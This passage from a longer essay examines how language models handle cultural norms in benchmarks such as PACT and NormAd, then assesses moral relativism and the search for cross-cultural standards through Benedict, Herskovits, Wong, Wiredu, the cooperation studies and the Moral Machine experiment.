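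Models often picked the option most people picked, but they were poor at recognising which scenarios divided people. To measure this, the researchers ran each model with 20 personas and checked whether its answers varied more on the scenarios where human answers varied more. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT. The correlation measures only how divided the answers were, so if 70 per cent of people chose the norm and 70 per cent of the model's personas rejected it, the two would count as equally divided. Small human groups also add noise, which lowers the correlation even for a good model.

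Another of the study's measures may make some models look closer to people than they are. Llama's rate of choosing the preference was only 3 points from the human rate of about 27 per cent. But the published gaps for models without personas match the differences between overall rates, so a model could be too strict in half the scenarios and too lenient in the rest and still show no gap.

### The guest, the migrant and the dissenter

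A developer could avoid this weighing by having the model always recommend the country's norm or always follow the person's stated preference. Both policies work well enough in easy cases, but they fail in different ways when the person doesn't fit the country's norm.

The diner from Niger is a guest in the United States. American waiters depend on tips, so rounding the bill to the nearest dollar would cost the waiter money, and it is better to follow the norm. Another PACT item has a visitor invited to a private sauna in Finland, where the norm is to enter without a swimsuit or towel. If the visitor would be miserable naked, it is better to follow the visitor's preference, because keeping the towel would affect the host very little. Both people are guests, so the better answer depends less on that than on who would be worse off and by how much.

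Visitors may also want to conform more than the models' answers suggest. Participants in the human study said they would follow the norm 79 per cent of the time in a distant country, compared with 66 per cent at home. The models showed roughly the opposite pattern, allowing preferences least often when the actor and receiver came from the same country. A visitor who asks about local manners probably wants to know how to follow them, even if treating foreigners leniently is kind.

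For a migrant, it is unclear which norm the first policy means. Suppose an engineer grew up in Seoul, has worked in Amsterdam for ten years, and now has to tell a newly arrived Korean colleague about a mistake. PACT sets its scenes in the receiver's country and would use that country's norm, but here the receiver is Korean and the office is Dutch. The engineer may have adopted Dutch frankness, kept Korean tact, or learned to switch between them. If the model follows her stated preference, it doesn't have to guess which. But if she says she prefers to be direct, the model should still mention that her colleague may take it as a public humiliation, because she asked for help with him and can't tell from her own preference how he will react.

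A dissenter knows the norm and rejects it. In one PACT item, a visitor in Afghanistan is about to go out with her hosts and can cover her hair or wear a loose scarf around her neck. Suppose instead that she is an Afghan woman who objects to covering her hair. A model that always recommends the norm would support the people who enforce it on her, and might present covering as her culture's view, as though she weren't part of that culture. But simply encouraging her to leave her hair uncovered would be reckless, because the authorities may punish her. The model should describe the risk accurately and leave the choice to her.

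Sometimes most people themselves disagree with their country's documented norm. In one scenario set in Brazil, a friend in a market queue waves a person ahead, and the norm is to accept. Between 83 and 100 per cent of participants, depending on the group, would have preferred to wait their turn, although many thought that most people would find jumping the queue appropriate. The models chose waiting at most 20 per cent of the time. The groups were small, but if the result is right, models that recommend the norm are promoting a custom that people follow mainly because they think others believe in it.

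### Why not just ask?

A third policy is to ask the person, as some critics of cultural competence in health care have proposed. In *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (1998), Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García describe a nurse caring for a Latina woman after surgery. A Latino doctor said the patient seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse disagreed. She had learned in a course on cross-cultural medicine that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain, and this gave her a reason to disregard the signs of pain in her own patient.

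Tervalon and Murray-García proposed "cultural humility" in place of mastery of patients' cultures. They argued that clinicians should keep examining their own assumptions, work to reduce the power imbalance with their patients, and treat each patient as the authority on how culture matters in that patient's life. In practice, clinicians do much of this by asking the patient.

Kleinman and Benson also recommend asking, and they describe a case that shows why. A Mexican man in California was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly because he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and didn't have the time. The staff suspected that his cultural beliefs about the illness were very different from theirs, but he understood HIV and its treatment well. A model with a perfect list of Mexican health beliefs would have made the same mistake.

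Kleinman and Benson advise clinicians to ask what is most at stake for the patient, and to find out whether ethnic identity matters to the patient before taking it into account. They also warn that attention to cultural difference can seem intrusive and make people feel singled out. A chatbot that asked for the user's ethnicity in response to every question about a headache would deserve the same criticism.

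Asking works best when the person knows the answer. The migrant engineer can say how direct she likes to be, and the father can explain his shifts. The guest at the restaurant can't tell the model how Americans tip, because that is what he wants to know. A model also needs some cultural knowledge to ask good questions. If it hasn't learned that public criticism can be humiliating in some offices, it is unlikely to ask whether anyone else will be in the room.

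People can't always answer freely, either. CCBench, for example, includes an Afghan norm of leaving medical decisions to a husband or father. If a woman types that her husband will decide, she may be stating her own wish, or he may be reading over her shoulder. Asking again won't necessarily reveal which. The model can at least explain the treatment to her in full and make clear that the decision can also be hers.

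One person's answer also doesn't show what everyone affected wants. The user in Seoul may sincerely say that honesty matters more to her than harmony. That is good evidence of what she wants, but her coworker is the one who would be corrected in front of the office, and he isn't part of the conversation. To predict his reaction, the model has to rely on what she can tell it about him and, if she has only just met him, on the norm.

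## Is the right answer relative to a culture?

The user in Seoul might want to know which course is right, whatever her colleagues expect. Some people would say that an action is right whenever the local culture approves of it. If so, an accurate key to Korean norms would also be a key to how people in Korea ought to behave. Many people find this view attractive, partly because the alternative seems to be telling other societies how to live. The view is a form of relativism, but that name covers several claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

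### Three claims called relativism

Descriptive relativism is a claim about what people think. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements that matter much more than whatever they agree on. For example, some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it. Fieldwork and surveys can support or count against descriptive relativism.

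Metaethical relativists think a moral judgement such as "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society's standards and false relative to another's, and that it isn't true or false in any further sense. Objectivists think moral judgements are ordinarily true or false for everyone.

The remaining claim, normative relativism, is about conduct. The philosopher David Wong defines it in *Moral relativism* (1998) as the doctrine that it is morally wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. A missionary who thinks polygamy is wrong everywhere can accept descriptive relativism and reject the other two claims. A metaethical relativist can reject normative relativism if he should interfere by the standards of his own society.

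Good advice can vary from place to place even if all three claims are false. Suppose it is wrong everywhere to humiliate people without a good reason. Correcting a coworker in front of others might humiliate him in Seoul but hardly bother him in Amsterdam, so the rule would forbid it in one office and allow it in the other. A developer can therefore want a chatbot to give different advice in the two cities without being a relativist.

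Metaethical relativists also have to decide whose standards count. Agent relativists use the standards of the person who acted, and appraiser relativists use those of the person judging the action. If a Dutch engineer judges something her Korean colleague did, an agent relativist would apply Korean standards and an appraiser relativist would apply Dutch ones. Only agent relativism gives a chatbot a straightforward reason to apply the norms of the user's country, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes appraiser relativism as the more common position.

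### What the anthropologists wrote

Relativism became influential in the twentieth century largely through the American anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, who included Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits. Benedict (1934), in *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, compared customs to speech sounds. Each language uses only some of the many sounds people can make, and in her view each society likewise selects only some of the possible ways to behave.

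One of Benedict's examples came from the Kwakiutl, a people on the Pacific coast of North America, as observers described them in the late nineteenth century. The Kwakiutl treated any death in the family as an insult, which they could wipe out by making somebody else mourn. When a chief's sister and her daughter travelled to Victoria and never came back, the chief gathered a war party, which found seven men and two children asleep and killed them. Afterwards, according to the account Benedict quotes, the warriors "felt good". She pointed out that her own society would consider people who felt good after such a raid abnormal, whereas among the Kwakiutl the misfits were those who found it repugnant.

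Benedict was writing mainly about mental illness, but she extended the conclusion to ethics. Morality, she wrote, "differs in every society, and is a convenient term for socially approved habits." She added that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" had historically been synonymous. Her examples support the claim that morality differs, but they don't show that the two phrases mean the same thing. If the phrases were synonymous, anyone who said "we have always done this, and it is wrong" would be contradicting themselves. But reformers often say such things, and even their opponents understand them.

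Herskovits took relativism into international politics. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he wrote a response to a UNESCO survey on human rights in 1947, and the association's Executive Board submitted it to the United Nations commission drafting a declaration of rights. In its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), the association asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone without simply expressing the values of Western Europe and America. The worry was reasonable, because colonial powers had long called other peoples backward to justify ruling and exploiting them.

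The statement has three numbered principles:

1. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
2. Nobody has discovered a technique for evaluating cultures, and this scientific fact "validates" respect for the differences between them.
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's beliefs is to that extent less applicable to humanity as a whole.

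The second principle was a good reply to officials who claimed that science had proved Europeans superior, but it is a poor argument for respect. Someone who cannot rank cultures has no more reason to respect them all than to be indifferent to them all. The first principle offers a reason for respect, but it is a claim about what people in every culture need, so Herskovits was relying on at least one standard that he thought held everywhere.

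He also had to address tyranny, since the American Anthropological Association was writing two years after the Second World War. Where a state oppresses its own people or tries to conquer weaker ones, he suggested, "underlying cultural values" might restrain it, because a political system is only a small part of a culture. That may work in some countries, but a culture's deeper values could also support the government, and the statement doesn't cover that case. The association later changed its position, and its declaration accepts an ethical responsibility to oppose any society that denies its own members the full realisation of their humanity.

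Hofstede's view resembles the second principle. He writes in *Cultures And Organizations* that there are no scientific standards for considering one group intrinsically superior or inferior to another. He borrowed a definition of cultural relativism from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, in which one culture has no absolute criteria for calling another's activities "low" or "noble". Hofstede thought people could still apply their own standards to another society, but asked them to think twice and learn about it first.

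This is sensible advice that an objectivist could follow. It doesn't commit anyone who uses Hofstede's dimensions to metaethical relativism. According to one of his summary tables, people in collectivist societies believe that harmony should always be maintained, while people in individualist societies believe that an honest person speaks their mind. The table describes both beliefs without recommending either.

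### The argument from disagreement

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought that his field's data had done more than its theories to make people doubt moral absolutes. Geertz, in *Anti Anti Relativism*, mentions customs and vocabularies among the examples. To get from such data to metaethical relativism, however, we need an argument like this one:

1. Moral views differ deeply between cultures.
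2. No standard outside all cultures can settle these differences.
3. So a moral answer is right only relative to a culture.

People sometimes skip the second premise and argue from disagreement alone. The American philosopher James Rachels objected that disagreement doesn't prove there is no fact to disagree about. Some societies have believed the earth is flat and others that it is round, and nobody concludes that its shape depends on the society. Rachels was right about this shortened argument. But a relativist can reply that we know how to find out the shape of the earth, and that no similar investigation would tell us whether polygamy is wrong. That reply depends on the second premise, so the relativist has to defend it.

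The first premise is questionable. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubted that anthropologists had ever established a fundamental moral disagreement between cultures. An apparent conflict of values may come from different beliefs about the facts.

Benedict's article reports that people on the Melanesian island of Dobu regarded a good crop of yams as a confession of theft, because they believed gardeners used magic to draw yams out of their neighbours' gardens. An outsider who considers the successful gardener innocent may agree with the Dobuans that theft is wrong. They disagree about whether magic can move yams.

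The Kwakiutl raid is harder to explain this way. Benedict made clear that the avengers didn't hold their victims responsible for the death they were mourning, so learning that the victims were innocent wouldn't have stopped them. This looks like a real difference in values. The evidence is thin, though, since she wrote only a few lines about the raid and didn't mention whether anyone in the war party had doubts.

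Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist reply that the factual explanation may account for some moral disagreements but not many others, such as those about eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. These disagreements may survive agreement on the facts. But people in the same town, and even the same family, disagree about all three, so the examples are much weaker evidence of moral disagreement between cultures than of moral disagreement between people.

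The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a more general objection to the first premise. If we translated a foreign word as "tree" and then found that its speakers seemed to be wrong about nearly everything to do with trees, we would conclude that we had mistranslated the word. Davidson thought the same was true of moral words, so we couldn't recognise a people's views as moral unless they agreed with us about a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree", since people can find very different things funny without making us suspect the translation. Even if Davidson was right, his argument allows plenty of disagreement beyond the basics.

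J. David Velleman, another American philosopher, defends relativism without relying on disagreement. He argues that communities construct different kinds of action, and that people's reasons for acting depend on their community's need to make sense of one another. On this view, an office in Amsterdam and an office in Seoul might not share an action called "correcting a colleague in public". The same behavior could count as helping a colleague in Amsterdam and shaming him in Seoul. The two offices wouldn't be contradicting each other, but nobody could show that one way of working was better.

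Velleman's description of the offices seems plausible, but an objectivist can accept most of it. The two groups may shame people in different ways and still both have reason not to. To answer the objectivist, Velleman has to show that even the reason not to shame people holds only from a community's own perspective. That is much more controversial than the claim that gestures and words mean different things in different places.

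### Can anything settle a moral disagreement?

Objectivists usually defend moral truth by explaining why people get it wrong. At least one side in a dispute may have made a factual or logical mistake, or been misled by self-interest or prejudice. This explains a good deal of the history of slavery. But as a general explanation it needs evidence, because we can't assume that people are biased just because they disagree with us.

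Relativists answer that many disputes come from different moral frameworks, and that neither side has to be less reasonable or less informed than the other. Objectivists have proposed ways of judging between frameworks, some based on Kant's account of reason and others on Aristotle's account of human nature. Relativists point out that philosophers disagree about these proposals too.

If lasting disagreement among reasonable people shows that there is no objective truth about morality, then lasting disagreement about metaethical relativism shows that there is no objective truth about relativism either. A relativist could accept this and say that relativism is true only in some frameworks, but then an objectivist has no reason to adopt it. Or the relativist could argue that philosophical disputes about morality are easier to settle than moral disputes, but the history of philosophy provides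 little evidence for this.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who accepts them could instead be a moral sceptic, who thinks nobody knows what is right, or could hold that moral judgements aren't true or false at all. A relativist needs a further reason to think that a group's standards make an answer right for its members.

Gilbert Harman, one of relativism's best-known defenders, offered such a reason. He argued that saying someone ought to do something implies that they have reasons that could motivate them to do it. In his view, people usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave. If the Kwakiutl chief had no agreement with the strangers he killed and no other motive to spare them, it would be a mistake, on Harman's account, to say he ought to have spared them.

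The chief's case suggests why many philosophers reject Harman's starting point. If Harman were right, people could escape an obligation by not caring about it. Harman does explain why it may be useless to tell someone what they ought to do when they share none of your concerns, but it can still be true that they ought to do it.

Wong's later theory, which he calls pluralistic relativism, is more modest. He thinks that morality exists to help people cooperate and live well, and that a morality that fails to do this isn't a true one. Several moralities can pass this test, often by ranking the same values differently. Some put family and community first, for example, and others put individual rights first. The theory fits the choice between honesty and harmony in the office better than it fits the raid. Reasonable people in both cities can value candour and tact, and there may be no single correct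 ranking of the two. The argument from disagreement is most convincing for differences like this one.

Another problem for relativists is that their theory seems to make the disagreement disappear. If a Korean who says "that was wrong" means wrong by Korean standards, and a Dutch colleague who says "that was fine" means fine by Dutch standards, both can be right, like people in two cities reporting different weather. Yet in a shared meeting, they still have to decide whether to speak up. A relativist can say that they disagree about what to do. That seems right, but then labelling each answer with its culture doesn't tell them how to act.

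Ordinary people don't all agree on whether the right answer to a moral question depends on culture. Researchers have described a moral disagreement to participants and asked whether more than one side could be right. Participants were more likely to say that only one could be right when the issue was robbery than when it was abortion, and when the two sides came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones. Two annotators who agree on what every Korean norm is might therefore still disagree about whether a reply that rejects one is mistaken.

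### Does relativism require tolerance?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a popular form of relativism contradicted itself. People who hold it say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and then conclude that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. But they mean this "wrong" to apply to every society. If it means only "wrong for our society", other societies may have no reason to leave anyone alone.

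In his statement, Herskovits wrote that an evangelical religious tradition, along with economic expansion and control of armaments, had led Western countries to treat cultural differences as a summons to action. He called the consequences "disastrous for mankind". If standards are relative to the culture they come from, however, a missionary whose culture required him to stamp out other religions acted rightly by the only standards that applied to him. Herskovits was right to condemn colonial rule, but to do so he needed a standard that applied to the colonisers whether or not they accepted it.

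The best relativist answer I know of would be too strong if it rested on relativism alone, and Wong's doesn't.

Wong combines metaethical relativism with the ethical principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose a right to free speech is justified in our society, while another society restricts its press for the good of the community. If metaethical relativism is true, the other society's members may have no reason to accept any argument we give against the restrictions, even if they make no mistakes of fact or logic. Wong's principle would then require us not to interfere.

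This avoids the contradiction, because the tolerance comes from the principle and relativism only adds to the cases the principle covers. But only people who accept the principle have this reason to be tolerant, and Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist. In his later work, Wong argues that any adequate morality must include a commitment to peaceful relations with people who disagree, since serious disagreements are inevitable and morality is supposed to help people cooperate. That is a better argument for tolerance, but it comes from the part of his theory that applies to everyone.

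Objectivists can be tolerant too, because thinking a society is wrong about something doesn't commit anyone to interfering with it. Some psychological studies have found that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant, but this correlation doesn't show that relativism gives them a good reason to be.

Judging a culture is also different from interfering with it, although normative relativism forbids both. If a user asks a chatbot whether a local custom is fair, an honest answer doesn't force anything on anyone. Williams thought we should hold back from judging only when a way of life is so remote that we couldn't really adopt it, such as that of a medieval samurai. Chatbot users live in the present, and many deal with other cultures every day, so this exception would rarely apply to them.

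### Which group?

Metaethical relativists say that moral truth depends on a group, but everyone belongs to several. Hofstede lists layers of culture within one person, including nation, region, ethnicity, religion, language, gender, generation, social class and employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose religion and nation have opposing values on abortion. A relativist has to say which group's values are correct for that person, or accept that abortion is both right and wrong for them.

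The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the user in Seoul is 28 and works for the local branch of a Dutch bank. Suppose also that most Koreans would expect her to hint at a mistake, most people her age would expect her to mention it plainly in private, and the bank tells her in its staff handbook to raise it in the meeting. There is no single culturally right answer until somebody decides which group counts. If one of the groups decides, the others can object that it has favoured itself. If the decision rests on a standard outside all of them, the relativist has accepted the kind of standard they denied in the second premise.

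One way to avoid choosing a group is to make moral truth relative to each individual, but this leaves no shared standard by which the individual could be mistaken. A chatbot that followed this view could only repeat a user's values back to her, which would be little help if she wanted to know whether she was right.

A group also has members who reject its norms. Benedict describes a kind Dobuan man who enjoyed work and liked to be helpful. His neighbours, who feared that anyone might poison them, laughed at him and considered him crazy. If morality is just socially approved habit, he was wrong to be helpful. Benedict seems to have sympathised with people like him. She recommended that every society learn to tolerate and appreciate its less usual members, though she defended this as good for mental health and not as a moral duty.

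A more careful relativist can say that a society's fundamental standards determine what is right, and that most of its members may have misunderstood what those standards require. This allows some dissenters to be right. Americans who opposed slavery before the Civil War, for example, could appeal to values that their compatriots already claimed to hold. But this view doesn't help a dissenter who objects to the fundamental standards themselves. If Benedict was right that fear and distrust pervaded the whole culture of Dobu, the helpful man had no shared values to appeal to.

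Someone also has to say what the fundamental standards are, and that person may have an interest in the answer. The philosopher Uma Narayan has argued that people with power may adopt foreign technology and institutions without complaint, then condemn women's demands for equality as a betrayal of tradition. A practice can come to seem essential to a culture because influential people, including colonial rulers, have described it that way.

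Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher, argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that outside observers tend to describe a culture as a single, coherent whole, while the people who live in it tell competing stories about what their traditions mean. A written guide to a country's customs almost has to take the observer's view to fit the country into a few pages. If a benchmark uses the guide as its answer key, and relativism makes whatever the key says morally true, then people in the country whose views did not prevail will be wrong by definition.

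Relativists could answer that a norm has authority only if the group's members have agreed to it. But the weaker members may have agreed because they had no better option. Their agreement would then make it prudent for them to comply, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to demand compliance. Another proposal is to count only the standards that reasonable and well-informed members would accept. This is more promising, but it is hard to explain why reasonable and well-informed outsiders shouldn't count too.

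Hofstede lists "whoever holds the power is right and good" among the beliefs of societies with very large power distance. This could accurately describe what many people in such a society think. But combined with a simple form of metaethical relativism, it would make the rulers right about everything, including how to treat the people who never accepted their authority.

These objections show that relativists can't avoid moral questions by deferring to a culture, because deciding who speaks for that culture is a moral choice. They don't prove that moral truth is the same for everyone.

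### Etiquette and morality

Relativism is much more plausible for manners. On Dobu, the polite thing to say on accepting a gift was "And if you now poison me, how shall I repay you this present?" In most other places this would be a bizarre accusation. But a visitor who asked what to say would have wanted the local phrase, and it would make no sense to reply that the Dobuans had the wrong one, because their convention made it polite.

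Even politeness isn't entirely a matter of convention. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, pointed out that not just anything could count as rude, because the word has criteria that its users share. Politeness may always involve showing some regard for other people, while local convention determines which words or gestures show it. That role for convention is enough to make an answer key appropriate. If the key accurately records the locally polite phrase, a model that gives a different one has made a mistake, and an objectivist and a relativist can agree on the grade.

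In the Kwakiutl raid, by contrast, we can ask what the warriors' own people thought, and according to Benedict they approved. A model that reported this would be showing cultural knowledge. But the approval doesn't obviously make it right to kill nine sleeping people, and a relativist who says it does must explain why the killers' approval counts and the victims' objections don't. The victims' own people may have had similar customs and would perhaps have done the same, but the two children who were killed had never agreed to die for someone else's grief.

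The difference lies in what the convention is for. Hardly anyone had a reason to object to the Dobuans' choice of a polite phrase, since another would have done just as well, but the victims of the raid had the strongest reason to object to the custom that killed them. Many norms fall between these cases, because breaking a rule of manners can hurt people and the rule itself can keep some people subordinate. A norm that women should cover their hair or take the minutes may appear in an etiquette guide, but the women it restricts can reasonably ask for a justification.

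The Seoul user's question contains both kinds of issue. If she wants to know how to phrase a criticism without insulting her coworker, Korean convention largely determines which answer is right. If the mistake will cost customers their savings and her boss wants it kept quiet, she needs to know whether to report it, and she can't learn that from a survey of how many Koreans would stay silent.

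## Are there standards that hold across cultures?

If every culture accepted some moral standard, a benchmark could use it without choosing a culture, and relativists and objectivists could agree on the grades. People have looked for such a standard in the conditions for communication, in anthropologists' records and in international agreements.

### What communication requires

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued in 1995 that there must be cultural universals, because people from different cultures do communicate, and they couldn't if their cultures had nothing in common. In the paper on "softmaxing", Mwesigwa applies this argument to AI evaluation and lists some of the abilities Wiredu thought everyone shares, such as applying general concepts to particular things and learning from examples.

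The argument has a gap, because communication between two cultures requires only that those two share something. Suppose one culture has concepts A and B, another has B and C, and a third has A and C. Each pair can talk about something, but no concept is common to all three. Wiredu fills the gap with a biological claim that human beings everywhere survive by acting on what they perceive and infer, so their basic ways of thinking are the same.

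That is plausible as a claim about how people think, but sharing a concept doesn't commit people to the same norm. A Dutch engineer and a Korean colleague can both understand what humiliation is and still disagree about when it is acceptable.

In *Reflections on Cultural Diversity*, Wiredu (2005) argues separately that morality in the strict sense is the same for everyone. By this he means the rules that bring people's often conflicting interests into some harmony, which a community needs to survive. The principle behind these rules, which he calls sympathetic impartiality, requires a proper concern for other people's interests. He expresses it as a version of the Golden Rule: don't act in a certain way unless you would consent to anyone acting that way with the positions reversed.

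The reversal has to include the other person's circumstances. George Bernard Shaw joked that people shouldn't do to others what they would like done to themselves, because tastes may differ. The user in Seoul might enjoy blunt criticism, but to apply the principle she has to consider whether she would consent to it if she were her coworker and felt humiliated by it. She still needs to know about him and his office to decide that.

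Wiredu thinks the principle rules out slavery, exploitation and unprovoked attacks on other countries. He points out that when the United Nations debates an accusation of aggression, the accused government denies the attack or claims that someone provoked it, rather than saying "so what?" This suggests that the government accepts the rule.

He leaves most other conduct to custom, including food, dress, mourning and the choice between majority rule and government by consensus. Nearly all the etiquette in NormAd would count as custom too. The principle therefore can't determine which table manners a benchmark should mark as correct, though it could stop the benchmark from rewarding a cruel custom.

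Wiredu also treats polygamy as custom. He imagines asking a Ghanaian man about to take a second wife whether he would accept the arrangement if he were one of the wives, and thinks the man could sincerely say yes. Asking the wives would be more reliable. The British philosopher R. M. Hare described a Nazi so fanatical that he would agree to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish, and an equally fanatical slave-owner could pass Wiredu's test. If the enslaved person's refusal rules out slavery, a wife's refusal should count as well.

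A bigger problem is that communities can survive without impartiality. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries by keeping the peace among free people and denying slaves the same protection. The need to survive explains why every society has some rules, but not why the rules should protect everyone. Impartiality may still be the right standard, but Wiredu needs another argument for it.

### What sixty societies praise

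Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' records for moral values that societies share. They start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, situations in which everyone involved can gain. They drew on game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and the theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven morally good.

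The researchers used an archive of ethnographies, detailed descriptions of societies usually written by people who have lived in them. They chose 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material, and collected 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

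They found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk showed that people there also valued respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
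| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

This is good evidence against the more extreme forms of descriptive relativism. The philosopher Jesse Prinz wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet identified any substantive universal moral rules. Curry and colleagues found seven plausible candidates, though their data don't establish that any of them is universal. The table has 264 findings out of a possible 420, and the records contain no clear judgement for the other 156. Societies with more written about them tended to show more of the values, so some gaps probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down.

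The coding rules also made positive findings easier to get. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The rule about theft covered stealing "from your group at least", so a society that praised raids on its neighbours might not have counted as an exception.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) reached a similar result in a larger test, *Moral universals*. They used software to search texts on 256 societies for words associated with the seven values, and found most of the values in most societies. However, the texts came from the same collection of ethnographies, so any bias in what anthropologists recorded would affect both studies.

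Critics have questioned whether the theory covers enough of morality. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* faults the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, mentioned the Indian taboo on killing cows, which they think is unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that people may regard cows as family, group symbols, signs of status or animals that deserve gratitude. With so many explanations available, the theory seems able to accommodate almost any norm.

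A shared standard doesn't have to cover all of morality, however. A more serious difficulty is that helping family, one of the seven values, includes avenging a dead relative and taking the family's side in a dispute. If universal approval were enough to make a value correct, a chatbot would have good grounds to recommend revenge. Applying Wiredu's principle would mean asking whether the family is in the right.

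### The same values in a different order

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society praised a value, but not how it ranked that value against others. Their impression was that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first.

David Wong gave an older example in his comment on the study. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men belonged to the same tradition and valued family and justice, so even members of one culture can rank its values differently.

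*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured differences in ranking on a much larger scale. Visitors to the experiment's website saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose who should be spared. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, the number of people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

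The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, which means that people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four.

Two countries can share such preferences and still disagree about a case. Suppose that both want to spare the young and also people who cross legally, with these invented weights:

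| | Weight on youth | Weight on crossing legally | Child crossing illegally or older person crossing legally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 | 3 | Spare the child |
| Country B | 2 | 4 | Spare the older person |

A survey that asked only whether people valued youth and obeying the law would find no difference between the two countries.

Awad and colleagues calculated the strength of all nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, according to KQED's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Ethics?*, includes Latin America, France, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The preference for sparing the young was much stronger in the Southern cluster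 than in the Eastern one.

The researchers standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters reflect how strong each preference was relative to other countries. Two countries could therefore land in different clusters even if both preferred to spare the young. Awad told MIT News that people agreed on the main preferences "to some degree", but that the degree varied.

The clusters are also fairly rough. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that Japan ranked first of all countries for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and that countries in a cluster don't all behave alike. Visitors to a website aren't a representative sample of their countries.

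Even a very common preference may be a poor standard. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the experiment, sparing the young. Participants also preferred, less strongly, to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow such preferences, but they warn that the public may be outraged if a car sacrifices a child.

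### The Universal Declaration and "Asian values"

A standard could also come from an explicit agreement. The best-known attempt is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Forty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against, eight abstained and two didn't vote.

The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came from several traditions. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission that prepared it, and Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chun Chang of China were among the commission's leading members. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men", and the final text uses "all human beings" instead. Chang argued against basing the rights on God or nature, because people with other beliefs couldn't accept that basis.

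Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and objected to the right to change one's religion. Pakistan's delegate, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the same right by citing the Qur'an. Their disagreement shows how hard it would have been to write down "the Muslim view" even then.

The best reason to doubt that the 1948 vote for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights showed agreement across cultures is that much of Asia and nearly all of Africa were under colonial rule and had no vote. Only four of the 58 member states were African, and one of them, South Africa, abstained as it was introducing apartheid. This partly supports the American Anthropological Association's worry in 1947 that a declaration might just express Western values. But in 1993, long after most colonies had become independent, 171 states at a conference in Vienna reaffirmed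 that human rights are universal.

Shortly before that conference, Asian governments had met in Bangkok. Their declaration accepted that human rights are universal, but said that countries should consider them in light of regional differences and historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Around the same time, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put order, family and community ahead of individual liberty. People called these priorities "Asian values".

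The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, with about 60 per cent of the world's people, has no single set of values. He cited the emperors Ashoka and Akbar, who promoted religious tolerance in India long before most European rulers did. He also doubted that authoritarian government explained Asia's economic growth. The 2025 individualism index supports his point about variety, placing Japan close to the United States and far from Bangladesh.

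Sen's examples show that tolerance isn't foreign to Asia. They are weaker evidence for rights, because an emperor who grants tolerance can also withdraw it. The American political scientist Jack Donnelly accepts that most traditional societies, including Western ones, had no concept of human rights in this sense. He argues that everyone needs them now because modern states and markets threaten people everywhere. He considers the general rights universal but thinks countries may reasonably differ in how they interpret and apply them.

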